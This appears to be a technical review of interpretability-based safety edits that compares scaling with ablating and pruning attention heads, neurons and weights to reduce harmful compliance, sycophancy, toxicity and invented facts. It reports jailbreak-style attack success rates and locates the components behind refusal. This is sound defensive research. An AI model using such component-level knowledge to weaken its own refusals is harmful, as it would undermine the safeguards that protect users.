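# Soft Reweighting versus Hard Ablation of Model Components as Safety Interventions

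## Model components and the ways to turn them down or off

Soft reweighting and hard ablation both change a trained language model's behavior by altering a small part of its internal computation. Hard ablation replaces the part's output with zero or another value unrelated to the current input. Soft reweighting multiplies the output by a factor to weaken or strengthen its effect. Safety researchers have applied both methods to behaviors they could trace to particular parts of a model, such as toxic language, invented facts and compliance with harmful requests. Comparing the methods requires some knowledge of transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, and especially of how they add up the outputs of their parts.

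### The parts and what they add

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from them and adds the result back, so the vector at a token position is the original one plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers affect one another. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. A written vector stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

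Each layer has two blocks, one of attention heads and one of neurons. For a stream x entering the layer:

x_mid = x + (sum of the head outputs)

x_next = x_mid + (sum of the neuron outputs)

Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and forms a weighted sum, z, of short vectors computed from the stream at those positions, often 64 or 128 numbers long. It then multiplies z by an output matrix W to get a vector that can be added to the stream. Standard code joins the z vectors of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's z by its own block of the large matrix and adding the products. A layer with 32 heads therefore adds 32 separate vectors to the stream, and an experimenter can change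 one without changing the other 31.

Neurons work on one position at a time. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the output of the neuron block as a sum in which each neuron contributes its activation, a single number, times a fixed vector. The activation comes from multiplying the stream by the neuron's input weights and applying a nonlinear function. A strongly active neuron therefore adds a large multiple of its vector to the stream, while an inactive one adds almost nothing.

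A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons. Learned features are an attempt to find units that each respond to one thing. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rebuild the stream from a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), puts the usual length of the list at 16 to 128 times the width of the stream. Each entry is a feature, and its contribution is again a number times a fixed vector. The rebuilt stream never quite matches the original, and small errors can accumulate over the layers. A researcher who wants to scale a feature by g can avoid these errors by adding (g − 1) times the feature's contribution to the original stream.

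The smallest unit is a single weight, which is one entry in a matrix. It contributes one product, the weight times its input, rather than a vector. Setting the weight to zero removes that product.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, become the probabilities of the next token. Because the final stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with a separate term for every head and neuron.

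### One formula for every intervention

Let a be a component's output, g the scaling factor and b a replacement value. Then nearly every intervention in this field has the form

a' = g·a + (1 − g)·b

| g | b | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | anything | no change |
| 0 | zero | zero ablation |
| 0 | the component's average output over a set of prompts | mean ablation |
| 0 | the component's output on a different prompt | resample ablation |
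| between 0 and 1 | zero | damping |
| between 0 and 1 | the average output | damping toward the average |
| above 1 | zero | amplification |

One reason to use a nonzero b is that later layers may never have received a zero from that component. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives this as the reason for mean ablation, which lowers the risk of activations that never occur in normal operation. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) split a head's output a into its average m and a part d that depends on the input, so that a = m + d. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only d.

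The choice between zero and the average also matters when a component is only partly turned down. Damping toward zero gives g·m + g·d, while damping toward the average gives m + g·d. Halving a head's output toward zero therefore also halves m, a constant offset that the rest of the model may depend on even though it carries no information about the input. Soft methods mostly set b = 0 anyway, which simplifies the formula to a' = g·a.

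So far g has been a fixed number. A gate makes it a function of the input, g(x). For example, a designer might set g to 0.2 whenever a small classifier flags the prompt as harmful and to 1 otherwise. The literature uses "gate" more loosely. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) learns one number between 0 and 1 for each head while the model's weights stay frozen, and describes the result as a soft ablation. These gates vary by task, but are the same for every prompt within a task. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a gate is either 0 or 1 at every token position.

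Some interventions, such as adding a bias to a head's attention scores, don't fit the formula. The bias changes which positions the head draws on, and that can alter z in any direction instead of making it longer or shorter.

### Four separate choices

The phrase "We ablated the safety heads" covers four choices: the unit to change (heads rather than neurons or features), the strength of the change (the values of g and b), the conditions under which it applies, and whether it exists only while the model runs or is saved in the weights. Whether a change is hard or soft doesn't determine whether it is permanent. Zero ablation can be limited to a single test run, and a scaling factor of 0.5 can be saved permanently in the weights.

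In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) looked for heads and neurons that support refusal of harmful requests. They then multiplied the output of the top 3% of heads by 2.0 and that of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5, for all inputs. They first did this during inference, then wrote the scaling that had worked best for each model into its weights. They also used zero ablation as a temporary test of whether the components matter.

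Zhang and colleagues compare "amplitude manipulation", which they describe as reversible, usually short-lived and needing little compute, with "targeted optimization", which is further training restricted to selected parts of the model. They rate targeted optimization as stronger and more lasting. Ablation and scaling are both forms of amplitude manipulation, so this comparison does not show which of the two works better. A change can also be made permanent without training, by multiplying a weight matrix by a constant factor and saving the result.

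Scaling a head's output by g is equivalent to scaling its output matrix W by g, because g·(Wz) = (g·W)z for any z. For example, take a head with z = (2, 1) and a W with rows (1, 0), (2, −1) and (0, 3). The head writes Wz = (2, 3, 3), which becomes (1, 1.5, 1.5) when g = 0.5. Halving W instead gives the rows (0.5, 0), (1, −0.5) and (0, 1.5), and multiplying by the same z gives (1, 1.5, 1.5) again. Elhage and colleagues read the output matrix as one block per head, so on that reading the edit changes no other head. For a neuron, the equivalent edit scales its write vector.

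If b is a nonzero constant, folding also requires adding a fixed vector, (1 − g)·b, to the layer. If g depends on the input, no single matrix can replace the gate, so it has to stay in the model as a separate operation. Anyone who has the weights can undo a factor of 0.5 by doubling the block, but permanently setting g to 0, which is called pruning, erases the block's values, and recovering them requires another copy of the model or new training.

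When scaling a neuron, it matters whether the factor is applied before or after the nonlinear function. Many current models use a function called SiLU, which maps u to u/(1 + e^(−u)). An input of 2 gives an activation of 1.76. Halving the activation gives 0.88, while halving the input gives 0.73. Halving a negative input can even increase the magnitude of the output, since an input of −2 gives −0.24 but an input of −1 gives −0.27. With the older ReLU function, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones alone, the placement makes no difference for factors of zero or more. At g = 0 it makes no difference for either function, because both map zero to zero, so the placement matters only for soft reweighting.

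Models with SiLU usually compute two numbers per neuron, apply SiLU to one of them, and multiply the result by the other. Scaling the neuron's output is equivalent to scaling the number that doesn't go through SiLU, but not to scaling the one that does.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose a researcher changes a to a'. The direct effect on a logit is what the component's own write contributes to the difference, with every other component held at its original value. If u is the vector that converts the stream into the logit of one particular token, the direct effect is (a' − a)·u, which equals (1 − g)·(b − a)·u. This is linear in g: a factor of 0.5 has exactly half the direct effect of full removal. (Models also rescale the stream before computing logits, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, hold that rescaling fixed so that the sum stays exact.)

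The total effect is the change in the logit when everything after the component recomputes. It need not be proportional to the change in the component's output. Later heads redistribute their attention weights and later neurons respond nonlinearly, so halving the output might preserve almost all of the component's original effect or almost none of it. If total effects were also linear, reweighting a component would produce a fraction of the effect of ablating it, and there would be little to compare.

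The two measures differ in practice. In a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer had a smaller total effect than direct effect for most prompts and layers, because later parts of the model partly made up for the loss (self-repair). They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removal should also disrupt whatever depends on that layer. The gap is not always wide. *Successor Heads* (2023) examines heads that take an item to the next in a sequence, such as Monday to Tuesday. It reports that this behavior accounts for 33% of a head's benefit to prediction when measured by direct effect and 27% by total effect, though the two measurements used different replacement values.

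In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, "reweighting" and ablation differ in more than strength. Reweighting scales only each component's direct contribution to the logits, whereas ablation changes the residual stream and so affects all later layers. A difference between their results could come from which paths are affected as easily as from how much the component is turned down.

### What to measure, and the question

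Safety papers often use three measures. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attempt to get past its refusals; some papers report the complement as the safety rate. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, and researchers usually test for it with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to each actual next token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

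Chu and colleagues' results for one of their models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, show why no single one of these measures is enough. After they wrote the amplification into its weights, attack success fell from 64% to 38%, even though they optimized the automated attack afresh on the edited model. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 9.9 to 10.9. But refusals of borderline harmless prompts rose from 31.6% to 48.3%, a large drawback in a model meant to be useful, and one that is hard to detect from perplexity.

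The question is whether soft reweighting or hard ablation does less collateral damage and lasts longer for the same suppression of the unwanted behavior. Halving the outputs of ten attention heads will nearly always do less collateral damage than removing the heads, but that is no advantage if the unwanted behavior also survives. A fair comparison adjusts the scaling factor, or the number of components, until both methods suppress the behavior equally, and then measures the damage. A change applied only during inference disappears as soon as someone runs the weights without it, and further training may still undo a change made to the weights.

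Soft reweighting may fail even where hard ablation works. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), removing carefully selected heads reduced how often the model complied with harmful requests, but multiplying the outputs of selected heads by 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0 produced weak, inconsistent changes.

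## Finding the components behind an unwanted behavior

Every intervention starts with a list of components to change. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, has 1,024 attention heads and more than 450,000 neurons, most of which have little to do with any one behavior. Researchers therefore score every component and keep the top few. The list's usefulness depends on what the score measures. For example, ranking heads by ablation shows which ones matter when they are removed (g = 0), but the order may differ when their outputs are halved (g = 0.5).

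### Ranking by correlation

The approach that requires the least compute is to look for components whose activity correlates with the behavior, without changing the model. It needs only one forward pass per example, because a single pass records every component's output. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the behavior from a component's output. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) probes each head of a Gemma-3 model for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, and finds high accuracy in only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers. The toxicity expertise score, which some damping methods use to choose neurons, also ranks them by correlation.

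A component can carry information that the rest of the model never uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads true and false answers from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke it down into learned features. Only 12 of the 100 features that the probe weighted most were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating features on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers. Ablating the same number of features found only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", whatever the right answer was, so even the effective features did not control honesty itself.

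Another problem with probes that pick a handful of neurons is that, when many neurons carry nearly the same signal, the fitting procedure keeps one more or less arbitrarily. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier search for neurons behind invented facts and found that 19 of the 22 selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B correlated above 0.7 with neurons the probe had not selected. Zeroing nine of the selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. This drop is statistically significant, but zeroing random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2%, and a safety edit would need to raise accuracy.

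Probes can also point to the wrong layer to ablate. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three kinds of sycophancy in a Gemma-2 model. The kinds were easiest to tell apart at layer 18, but ablating the directions that distinguished them had little effect there. The effect was largest at layer 22 for one kind and layer 26 for another.

### Ablating and patching one component at a time

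A direct way to test which components cause a behavior is to ablate each one in turn and measure the change. This takes one forward pass per component and prompt, so testing 1,024 heads on 100 prompts takes about 100,000 passes, which is manageable. Testing neurons takes far more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, if each position is tested separately.

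Ablation also disturbs everything a component does, so a head that handles grammar can look important for refusal. Activation patching is a narrower test, in which the researcher runs two prompts that differ in one respect, saves a component's output from the first run, and writes it over that component's output in the second. This is resample ablation with a carefully matched second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the swap matters. Writing values from a run without the behavior into a run with it ("noising", if the clean prompt is the one that shows the behavior) finds components that the behavior needs. The opposite swap ("denoising") finds components that are enough to restore the behavior. Neither swap finds components that handle only what the two prompts have in common.

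The choice of prompts can determine which attention heads a search identifies. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions with and without a user's wrong opinion. Patching between the two versions identified heads in early and late layers. They then added a control that swapped two answer letters, so that the correct letter changed without any user opinion. The late heads mattered there too, which suggests that they retrieve answers in general. The early heads mattered only when there was an opinion. Without the control, a researcher might well have ablated the late heads too, which the model appears to need to answer any question. Ablating a small set of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely changed accuracy on questions without an opinion.

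### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate each component's effect on a behavior, which avoids millions of separate runs. Let M be a score for the behavior, such as the logit of a compliant first word minus that of a refusing one, and let ∇M be its gradient with respect to a component's output a. The estimated effect of changing a to a' is (a' − a)·∇M. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once.

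Substituting the general formula for a' gives the estimate (1 − g)·(b − a)·∇M. The factor (1 − g) is the same for all components, so the ranking at g = 0.5 is identical to the ranking at g = 0. A gradient ranking therefore can't distinguish a head that responds to damping from one that responds only to removal.

The estimate is more accurate for small changes, though. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the leading error is ½·δᵀHδ, where δ = a' − a and H describes how the gradient changes. Since δ is proportional to (1 − g), this error is proportional to (1 − g)². If removing a component has an estimated effect of −2 and an error of 1, halving it has an estimated effect of −1 and an error of about 0.25.

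The errors can be large at full replacement. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated and measured effects for connections between components and finds only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). Kramár and colleagues identify two reasons the estimates can miss important components. An attention weight close to 0 or 1 has almost no gradient, even if a large change would move it, and a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. They recommend testing the top candidates with real patching, which removes false positives but can't recover a component that wasn't among those candidates. Zhang and Wang instead compute the size of the error term relative to the estimate and correct only the components where this ratio is high. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the correction that takes five small steps cut the error by up to 82%.

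### Which rankings work in practice

Most of these scores are based on one token, which suits a refusal better than flattery or a writing style. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (February 2026), Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues introduced generative causal mediation, which scores heads using whole responses. They collect a model's replies to paired prompts, such as a request for verse and the same request for prose. They then rerun the original prompt with one head's output patched in from the contrasting prompt. The head's score is the log-probability of the contrasting reply minus that of the original reply.

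The experiments aimed to induce refusal, reduce sycophancy and turn prose into verse in three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters, with 50 prompt pairs per task. Each intervention changed the top-ranked heads by adding the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, overwriting the output with a multiple of the contrasting average, or applying a trained adjustment. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the target concept, relevance and fluency. The table shows success rates averaged over models, tasks and 120 combinations of strength and number of heads.

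| How the heads were ranked | Adding the difference | Overwriting | Trained adjustment | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Linear probes | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Random choice | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Zero ablation | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Patching selected heads better than probes did overall, but most of its lead came from one method of changing the heads. With that method, patching scored 0.42 against 0.31 for probes on refusal, 0.76 against 0.67 on sycophancy and 0.36 against 0.15 on verse. When the heads' outputs were overwritten, probes did almost as well. Ranking heads by zero ablation beat probes under the first method but did worse than random choice under the other two, so a ranking that suits one intervention can be useless for another. The experiments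 did not include scaling factors between 0 and 1, so they don't show which ranking is best for damping. In some cases, changing every head at once worked just as well as selecting heads.

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods of selecting components for hard ablation. Each component was a row of a weight matrix, the set of weights that produces one number of the matrix's output. They first zeroed the 30% of rows that each method rated least important in Llama-3.1-8B, which should do little damage if the method is good. Perplexity was 98 with integrated gradients and 830 with layer-wise relevance propagation, both gradient-related methods, and 66 with a combination of the two. It was about 140,000 with ranking by average activation and 360,000 with Wanda, a pruning score based on weights and typical inputs. Yet these last two methods gave almost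 the same ranking from 8 text samples as from 128, while relevance propagation was the least stable of the five, so a stable ranking is not necessarily an accurate one.

The second test was to find rows that promote compliance with harmful requests more than with matched harmless ones. This requires a signed score, which some pruning methods use, because rows that promote refusal must stay. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing the rows chosen by the gradient-related methods raised refusal of hate and crime prompts to between 82% and 95%, with at most 8% refusal of the matched harmless prompts. Zeroing the rows chosen by average activation instead cut refusal of hate prompts from 49% to 12%. No method was best on every model. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation shared only 3% to 6% of their top rows, yet both lists worked, so neither can be the only location of refusal. The edits also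 raised refusals on a harder set of borderline harmless prompts from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

### Patching from a clean model

If fine-tuning has made a model misbehave, the best comparison may be with the original model. A researcher can run both on the same prompt and patch components from one into the other. An exploratory comparison did this with a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The search divided the model into 784 attention heads and 224 blocks of neurons, shortlisted the 200 units whose weights had changed most, and tested each alone. It then built up a set one unit at a time, rejecting any addition that hurt performance on science questions too much.

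The search ended with 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. On 36 held-out medical questions, the fine-tuned model gave 3 safe answers, the patched model 27 and the original model 30. Patching reduced unsafe answers from 29 to 1. The same procedure on a Llama model raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, but only after the limit on lost science performance was adjusted. Among the units tested, those with the largest weight changes did not have the largest effects (the rank correlation was −0.17), so weight changes would have been a poor guide to which units mattered.

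These tests are small, with one random seed and a language model as judge. The patch also replaces each head's output with a good value for the same prompt, which zeroing and damping can't do. Patching therefore locates heads that carry the difference between the models, but doesn't show that turning those heads down would help.

### Two heads that hide each other

Suppose heads A and B each write 1 toward answering a harmful request, and later neurons turn the sum into a compliance score of 4·min(1, A + B). (Two ReLU neurons can do this, because min(1, x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) when x is not negative.)

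| g for A | g for B | A + B | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |

Ablating both heads removes the behavior, but ablating either one alone changes nothing, so a one-at-a-time search assigns both zero importance. Gradients also miss the heads, because the score is flat around A + B = 2. Patching in the other direction finds them, because in a run where both heads write 0, restoring either one raises the score from 0 to 4. Soft reweighting can also fail in this example, because halving both heads has no effect.

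*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising can't fully recover circuits of this "OR" type. Denoising fails on "AND" circuits, where every part has to be present, so a thorough search needs both noising and denoising. Self-repair can hide a component in a similar way.

Ablating heads one at a time can miss heads that contribute to a behavior, and how often this happens varies by model. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) ablates a group of 21 heads in the vision-language model Qwen-VL 7B. For 85.5% of the answers this flipped, no single-head ablation was enough to flip the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%. Single-head ablations still moved the logits slightly when the answer stayed the same, so measuring logits instead of flipped answers finds some of the missed heads.

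### Controls

A selected set of components should first affect the behavior more than random sets of the same size do. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that ablating 50 selected neurons in Qwen3-4B cut the logit gap between refusing and complying by 64%, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. The random sets should come from the same layers because a selection method may have found the right layers without finding the right components. Eswar and colleagues ran this check for relevance propagation. The rows it selected produced 81% refusal on hate prompts and 77% on medical ones, compared with averages of 27% and 0.3% for random rows in the same layers.

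Layer matching is a poor control when the selected set is very large, because the control can share many heads with the set. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studies a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. Ablating the group removed 97.1% of the model's ability to exploit repeated text. Ablating a layer-matched control removed 90.5%, but that control shared 222 heads with the group. Ablating an equally large set from outside the group removed 2.9%.

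A stricter comparison uses the components ranked just below the cutoff. If intervening on them works as well as intervening on the selected ones, either the behavior involves more components than those selected, or the ranking distinguishes poorly among components near the top. The probe-only features of Tiwari and colleagues offer a similar comparison because they rank high on one list but not on the other. Cavus and colleagues propose an even stricter test, intervening on unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones, but leave it for later work.

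Finally, the effect must be measured on prompts that were not used to choose the components. If 1,024 heads had no effect and their scores were pure noise, the highest score would still be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) guards against this by screening heads on one set of prompts, ranking those that pass on a second, and fixing the list before measuring anything on a third. The gap between two groups of features can also shrink on new data. In Tiwari and colleagues' held-out test, features on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, and probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

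Testing on new prompts of the same kind is not enough if users will phrase things differently. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that steering even a random 3% of heads could succeed on 100% of the original prompts, but steering succeeded on only 10% to 30% of prompts from a different sycophancy dataset. The heads that Chen and colleagues found generalized better, with 8 of the top 10 recurring on trivia questions without answer letters. But when the user asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads made the model change its answer.

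## Removing components by zeroing, replacement and pruning

Once researchers have a list of components, they can remove them all by setting g = 0 in the general formula, which leaves a' = b. Each component's output then no longer depends on the input, and researchers only have to choose the replacement value b. An unsuitable value can do more damage than the loss of the component.

### Choosing the replacement value

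Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on three inputs out of four and 7 on the fourth, which contains the feature the neuron responds to. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to 4. Resample ablation sets it to 3 or 7, depending on which other input supplies the value. Peak ablation sets it to 3, the most common value. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) introduced peak ablation, which sorts a neuron's activations into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest one. Peak and zero ablation are nearly the same for the many neurons whose activations are usually near zero. They have different effects for a neuron like this one, because later layers have learned to work with 3 and 7 but have never received 0.

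*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage. "Deletion" is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. "Spoofing" is the insertion of false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different prompt or puts later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Resampling a 7 in the example is spoofing, because the 7 represents something the prompt doesn't contain. Zero, mean, peak and resample ablation all delete the same information, because none of the replacement values depends on the current input. Any difference in damage between them therefore comes from spoofing.

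Li and Janson use gradient descent to look for the constant replacement that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better, not even a random one, because its expected loss is an average of the losses under different constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median attention head or neuron block, the best constant caused 11% of the damage that zero ablation caused, 33% of the damage from mean ablation and 18% of the damage from resampling. So most of the importance that zero ablation assigned to a typical component came from using zero as the replacement.

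A fall in harmful answers after zeroing may likewise come partly from disruption to later layers. In optimal ablation, the best constant depends on the data used to fit it. A constant fitted to harmful answers would preserve those answers as well as any constant can, so a safety edit should use one fitted to harmless text.

Zeroing also has a practical drawback. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes experiments that ablate everything outside a small submodel. When the ablated parts were set to zero, the submodel needed more components to keep its performance.

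In 2024, Pochinkov and colleagues compared the replacements on two older models, OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B. They chose attention neurons (single entries of the heads' z vectors) at random, replaced 10% more of them at each step, and measured next-token prediction on 100,000 tokens of general text. The table gives results with half of the neurons replaced. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

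| Replacement | Loss, OPT-1.3B | Loss, Mistral-7B | Accuracy, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.24 | 1.89 | 60.1% |
| Peak | 2.93 | 2.35 | 51.3% |
| Mean | 3.09 | 2.43 | 49.7% |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 | 48.0% |
| Resampled from random inputs | 4.26 to 4.89 | 4.52 to 5.88 | 17.9% to 27.0% |

Peak values did the least damage, and resampling did by far the most. Mistral's perplexity rose from 6.6 to 10.5 with peak values, 12.1 with zeros and at least 92 with resampling. The differences among peak, mean and zero are small, and in OPT they are comparable to the variation between random choices of neurons. The resampling was unusually harsh because the values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text instead of a matched prompt. The order did not hold in RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, where resampling from random tokens gave the lowest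 loss once 90% of the neurons were ablated. Because the neurons were chosen at random, the experiment measured only collateral loss, not which replacement best suppresses a particular behavior.

### Selective pruning for unlearning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used pruning for machine unlearning, the removal of an ability or of particular data from a trained model without training it again from scratch. Their method, selective pruning, needs a "forget" dataset that shows the unwanted ability and a "retain" dataset that shows everything else. With z as a neuron's activation, the main version of the score is

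score = (average of |z| on forget data) / (average of |z| on retain data + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on the forget data and 0.1 on the retain data scores about 6. The method zeroes the highest-scoring neurons, usually 2% at a time, then recomputes all the scores to allow for self-repair.

Pochinkov and Schoots chose to remove programming ability as a safe stand-in for a dangerous skill. In OPT-6.7B, reducing next-token accuracy on code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on general text by 5%. When they reduced code accuracy by 80%, general-text accuracy fell by 20%.

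The choice of unit made a large difference. They took the drop in accuracy on code minus the drop on general text, and recorded the largest value that each kind of pruning reached within 20 steps. (A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the model's top ten, and the 50 most common tokens were left out.)

| Unit pruned | OPT-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the neuron blocks | 65.6 | 38.7 |
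| Attention neurons | 37.6 | 37.4 |
| Whole attention heads | 15.1 | 18.9 |

Whole heads were the worst unit to remove in both models. A head has dozens of attention neurons, and removing it takes out useful ones along with those that serve the unwanted ability. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that OPT's neuron blocks separate so well because of dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step and was used to train OPT but not Pythia. *FORGE* (2026) also found whole heads a poor unit to remove in GPT-2. Pruning the heads that contributed most to social bias reduced the bias by 73.9% and raised perplexity by 19.2%, while the paper's narrower weight edits reduced the bias by 94.1% and raised perplexity by 3.1%.

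Selective pruning also reduced toxic text with little loss of general performance, but a little more pruning could ruin the model. In Llama-2-7B, pruning 0.5% of each kind of neuron lowered the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, only from 33.6 to 33.0. After a second step of the same size, the score fell to 0 and perplexity rose above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots attribute the collapse to the loss of a few "critical neurons", probably ones with very large activations. The method doesn't guard against removing these neurons, because it scores each neuron by the ratio of its activation on the forget data to its activation on the retain data. A neuron that averages 60 on the forget data and 10 on the retain data gets the same score as one that averages 0.6 and 0.1, although removing it would disturb ordinary text far more. Pochinkov and Schoots did not test whether the model could relearn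 what it had lost.

### Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei et al., 2026) describes Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP). This method works on individual weights, using one score for what to remove and a separate score for what to protect.

The method starts from a set of harmful requests with harmful answers. Let L be the negative log-probability that the model gives to such an answer, so that a higher L means a less likely answer. The score of a weight w is

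I(w) = w · ∂L/∂w

averaged over the set. Setting w to zero changes it by −w, so the predicted change in L is −I(w). This is the same gradient estimate as in attribution patching, with a weight in place of a component's output. A negative score means that zeroing the weight should make harmful answers less likely, so the weight helps to produce them. A positive score means that the weight works against harmful answers, and it must stay.

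Earlier pruning methods often took the absolute value of this score and so mixed the two groups. B-TAP takes the absolute value only for its second score, which it computes on ordinary instructions with harmless answers. The aim of this second score is to avoid disturbing the model in either direction, so a large effect of either sign is a reason to protect a weight.

The selection then takes three steps:

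1. List the fraction q of weights with the most negative scores on harmful answers.
2. List the fraction p of weights with the largest absolute scores on benign answers.
3. Set to zero every weight that is on the first list but not on the second.

Here is the calculation for four invented weights, with q = 50% and p = 25%.

| Weight | Value | Gradient, harmful answers | Signed score | Gradient, benign answers | Absolute benign score |
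|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| B | −0.4 | 0.75 | −0.30 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.35 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

A and B are the candidates because they have the most negative scores. B also has the largest benign score, so it is protected and only A is zeroed. The predicted rise in L is 0.40, which multiplies the probability of the harmful answer by e^(−0.40), or about 0.67. If both selection steps had used absolute values, the candidates would have been A and D. Zeroing both would raise L by only 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05, because D was making the harmful answer less likely.

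Orgad and colleagues only ever set weights to zero, so their results don't show whether halving the same weights would work.

In practice the fractions are tiny, and the protected list is at least ten times as long as the candidate list. Orgad and colleagues computed each score from 412 examples. They searched for the p and q that gave the highest accuracy on trivia questions while bringing the harmfulness of answers below a threshold. The scores worked much better on plain text than on text with chat formatting, perhaps because the formatting leads the method to select weights that process the formatting itself.

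### Effects on harmful answers

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14B and 32B sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. B-TAP removed about 0.0005% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. Orgad and colleagues then tested the models on harmful requests, using several methods meant to bypass refusal. A classifier scored each response from 0, for a refusal or a harmless answer, to 1, for full and specific compliance.

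The hardest of the main tests used requests from the same collection as the pruning data. The three original models scored between 0.64 and 0.79 on it, and pruning could bring all three to 0.05 or less while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points. On requests from a different collection, the pruned models still scored 0.35 (Llama), 0.13 (Qwen 14B) and 0.46 (Qwen 32B), compared with 0.67 for the original Llama. The pruning settings differed between the two tests, which may explain some of this difference, but the near-total suppression clearly did not carry over in full. Four other kinds of bypass attempt were less successful to begin with, and pruning reduced their harmfulness by more than 75% in eight of nine comparisons and by 44% in the ninth.

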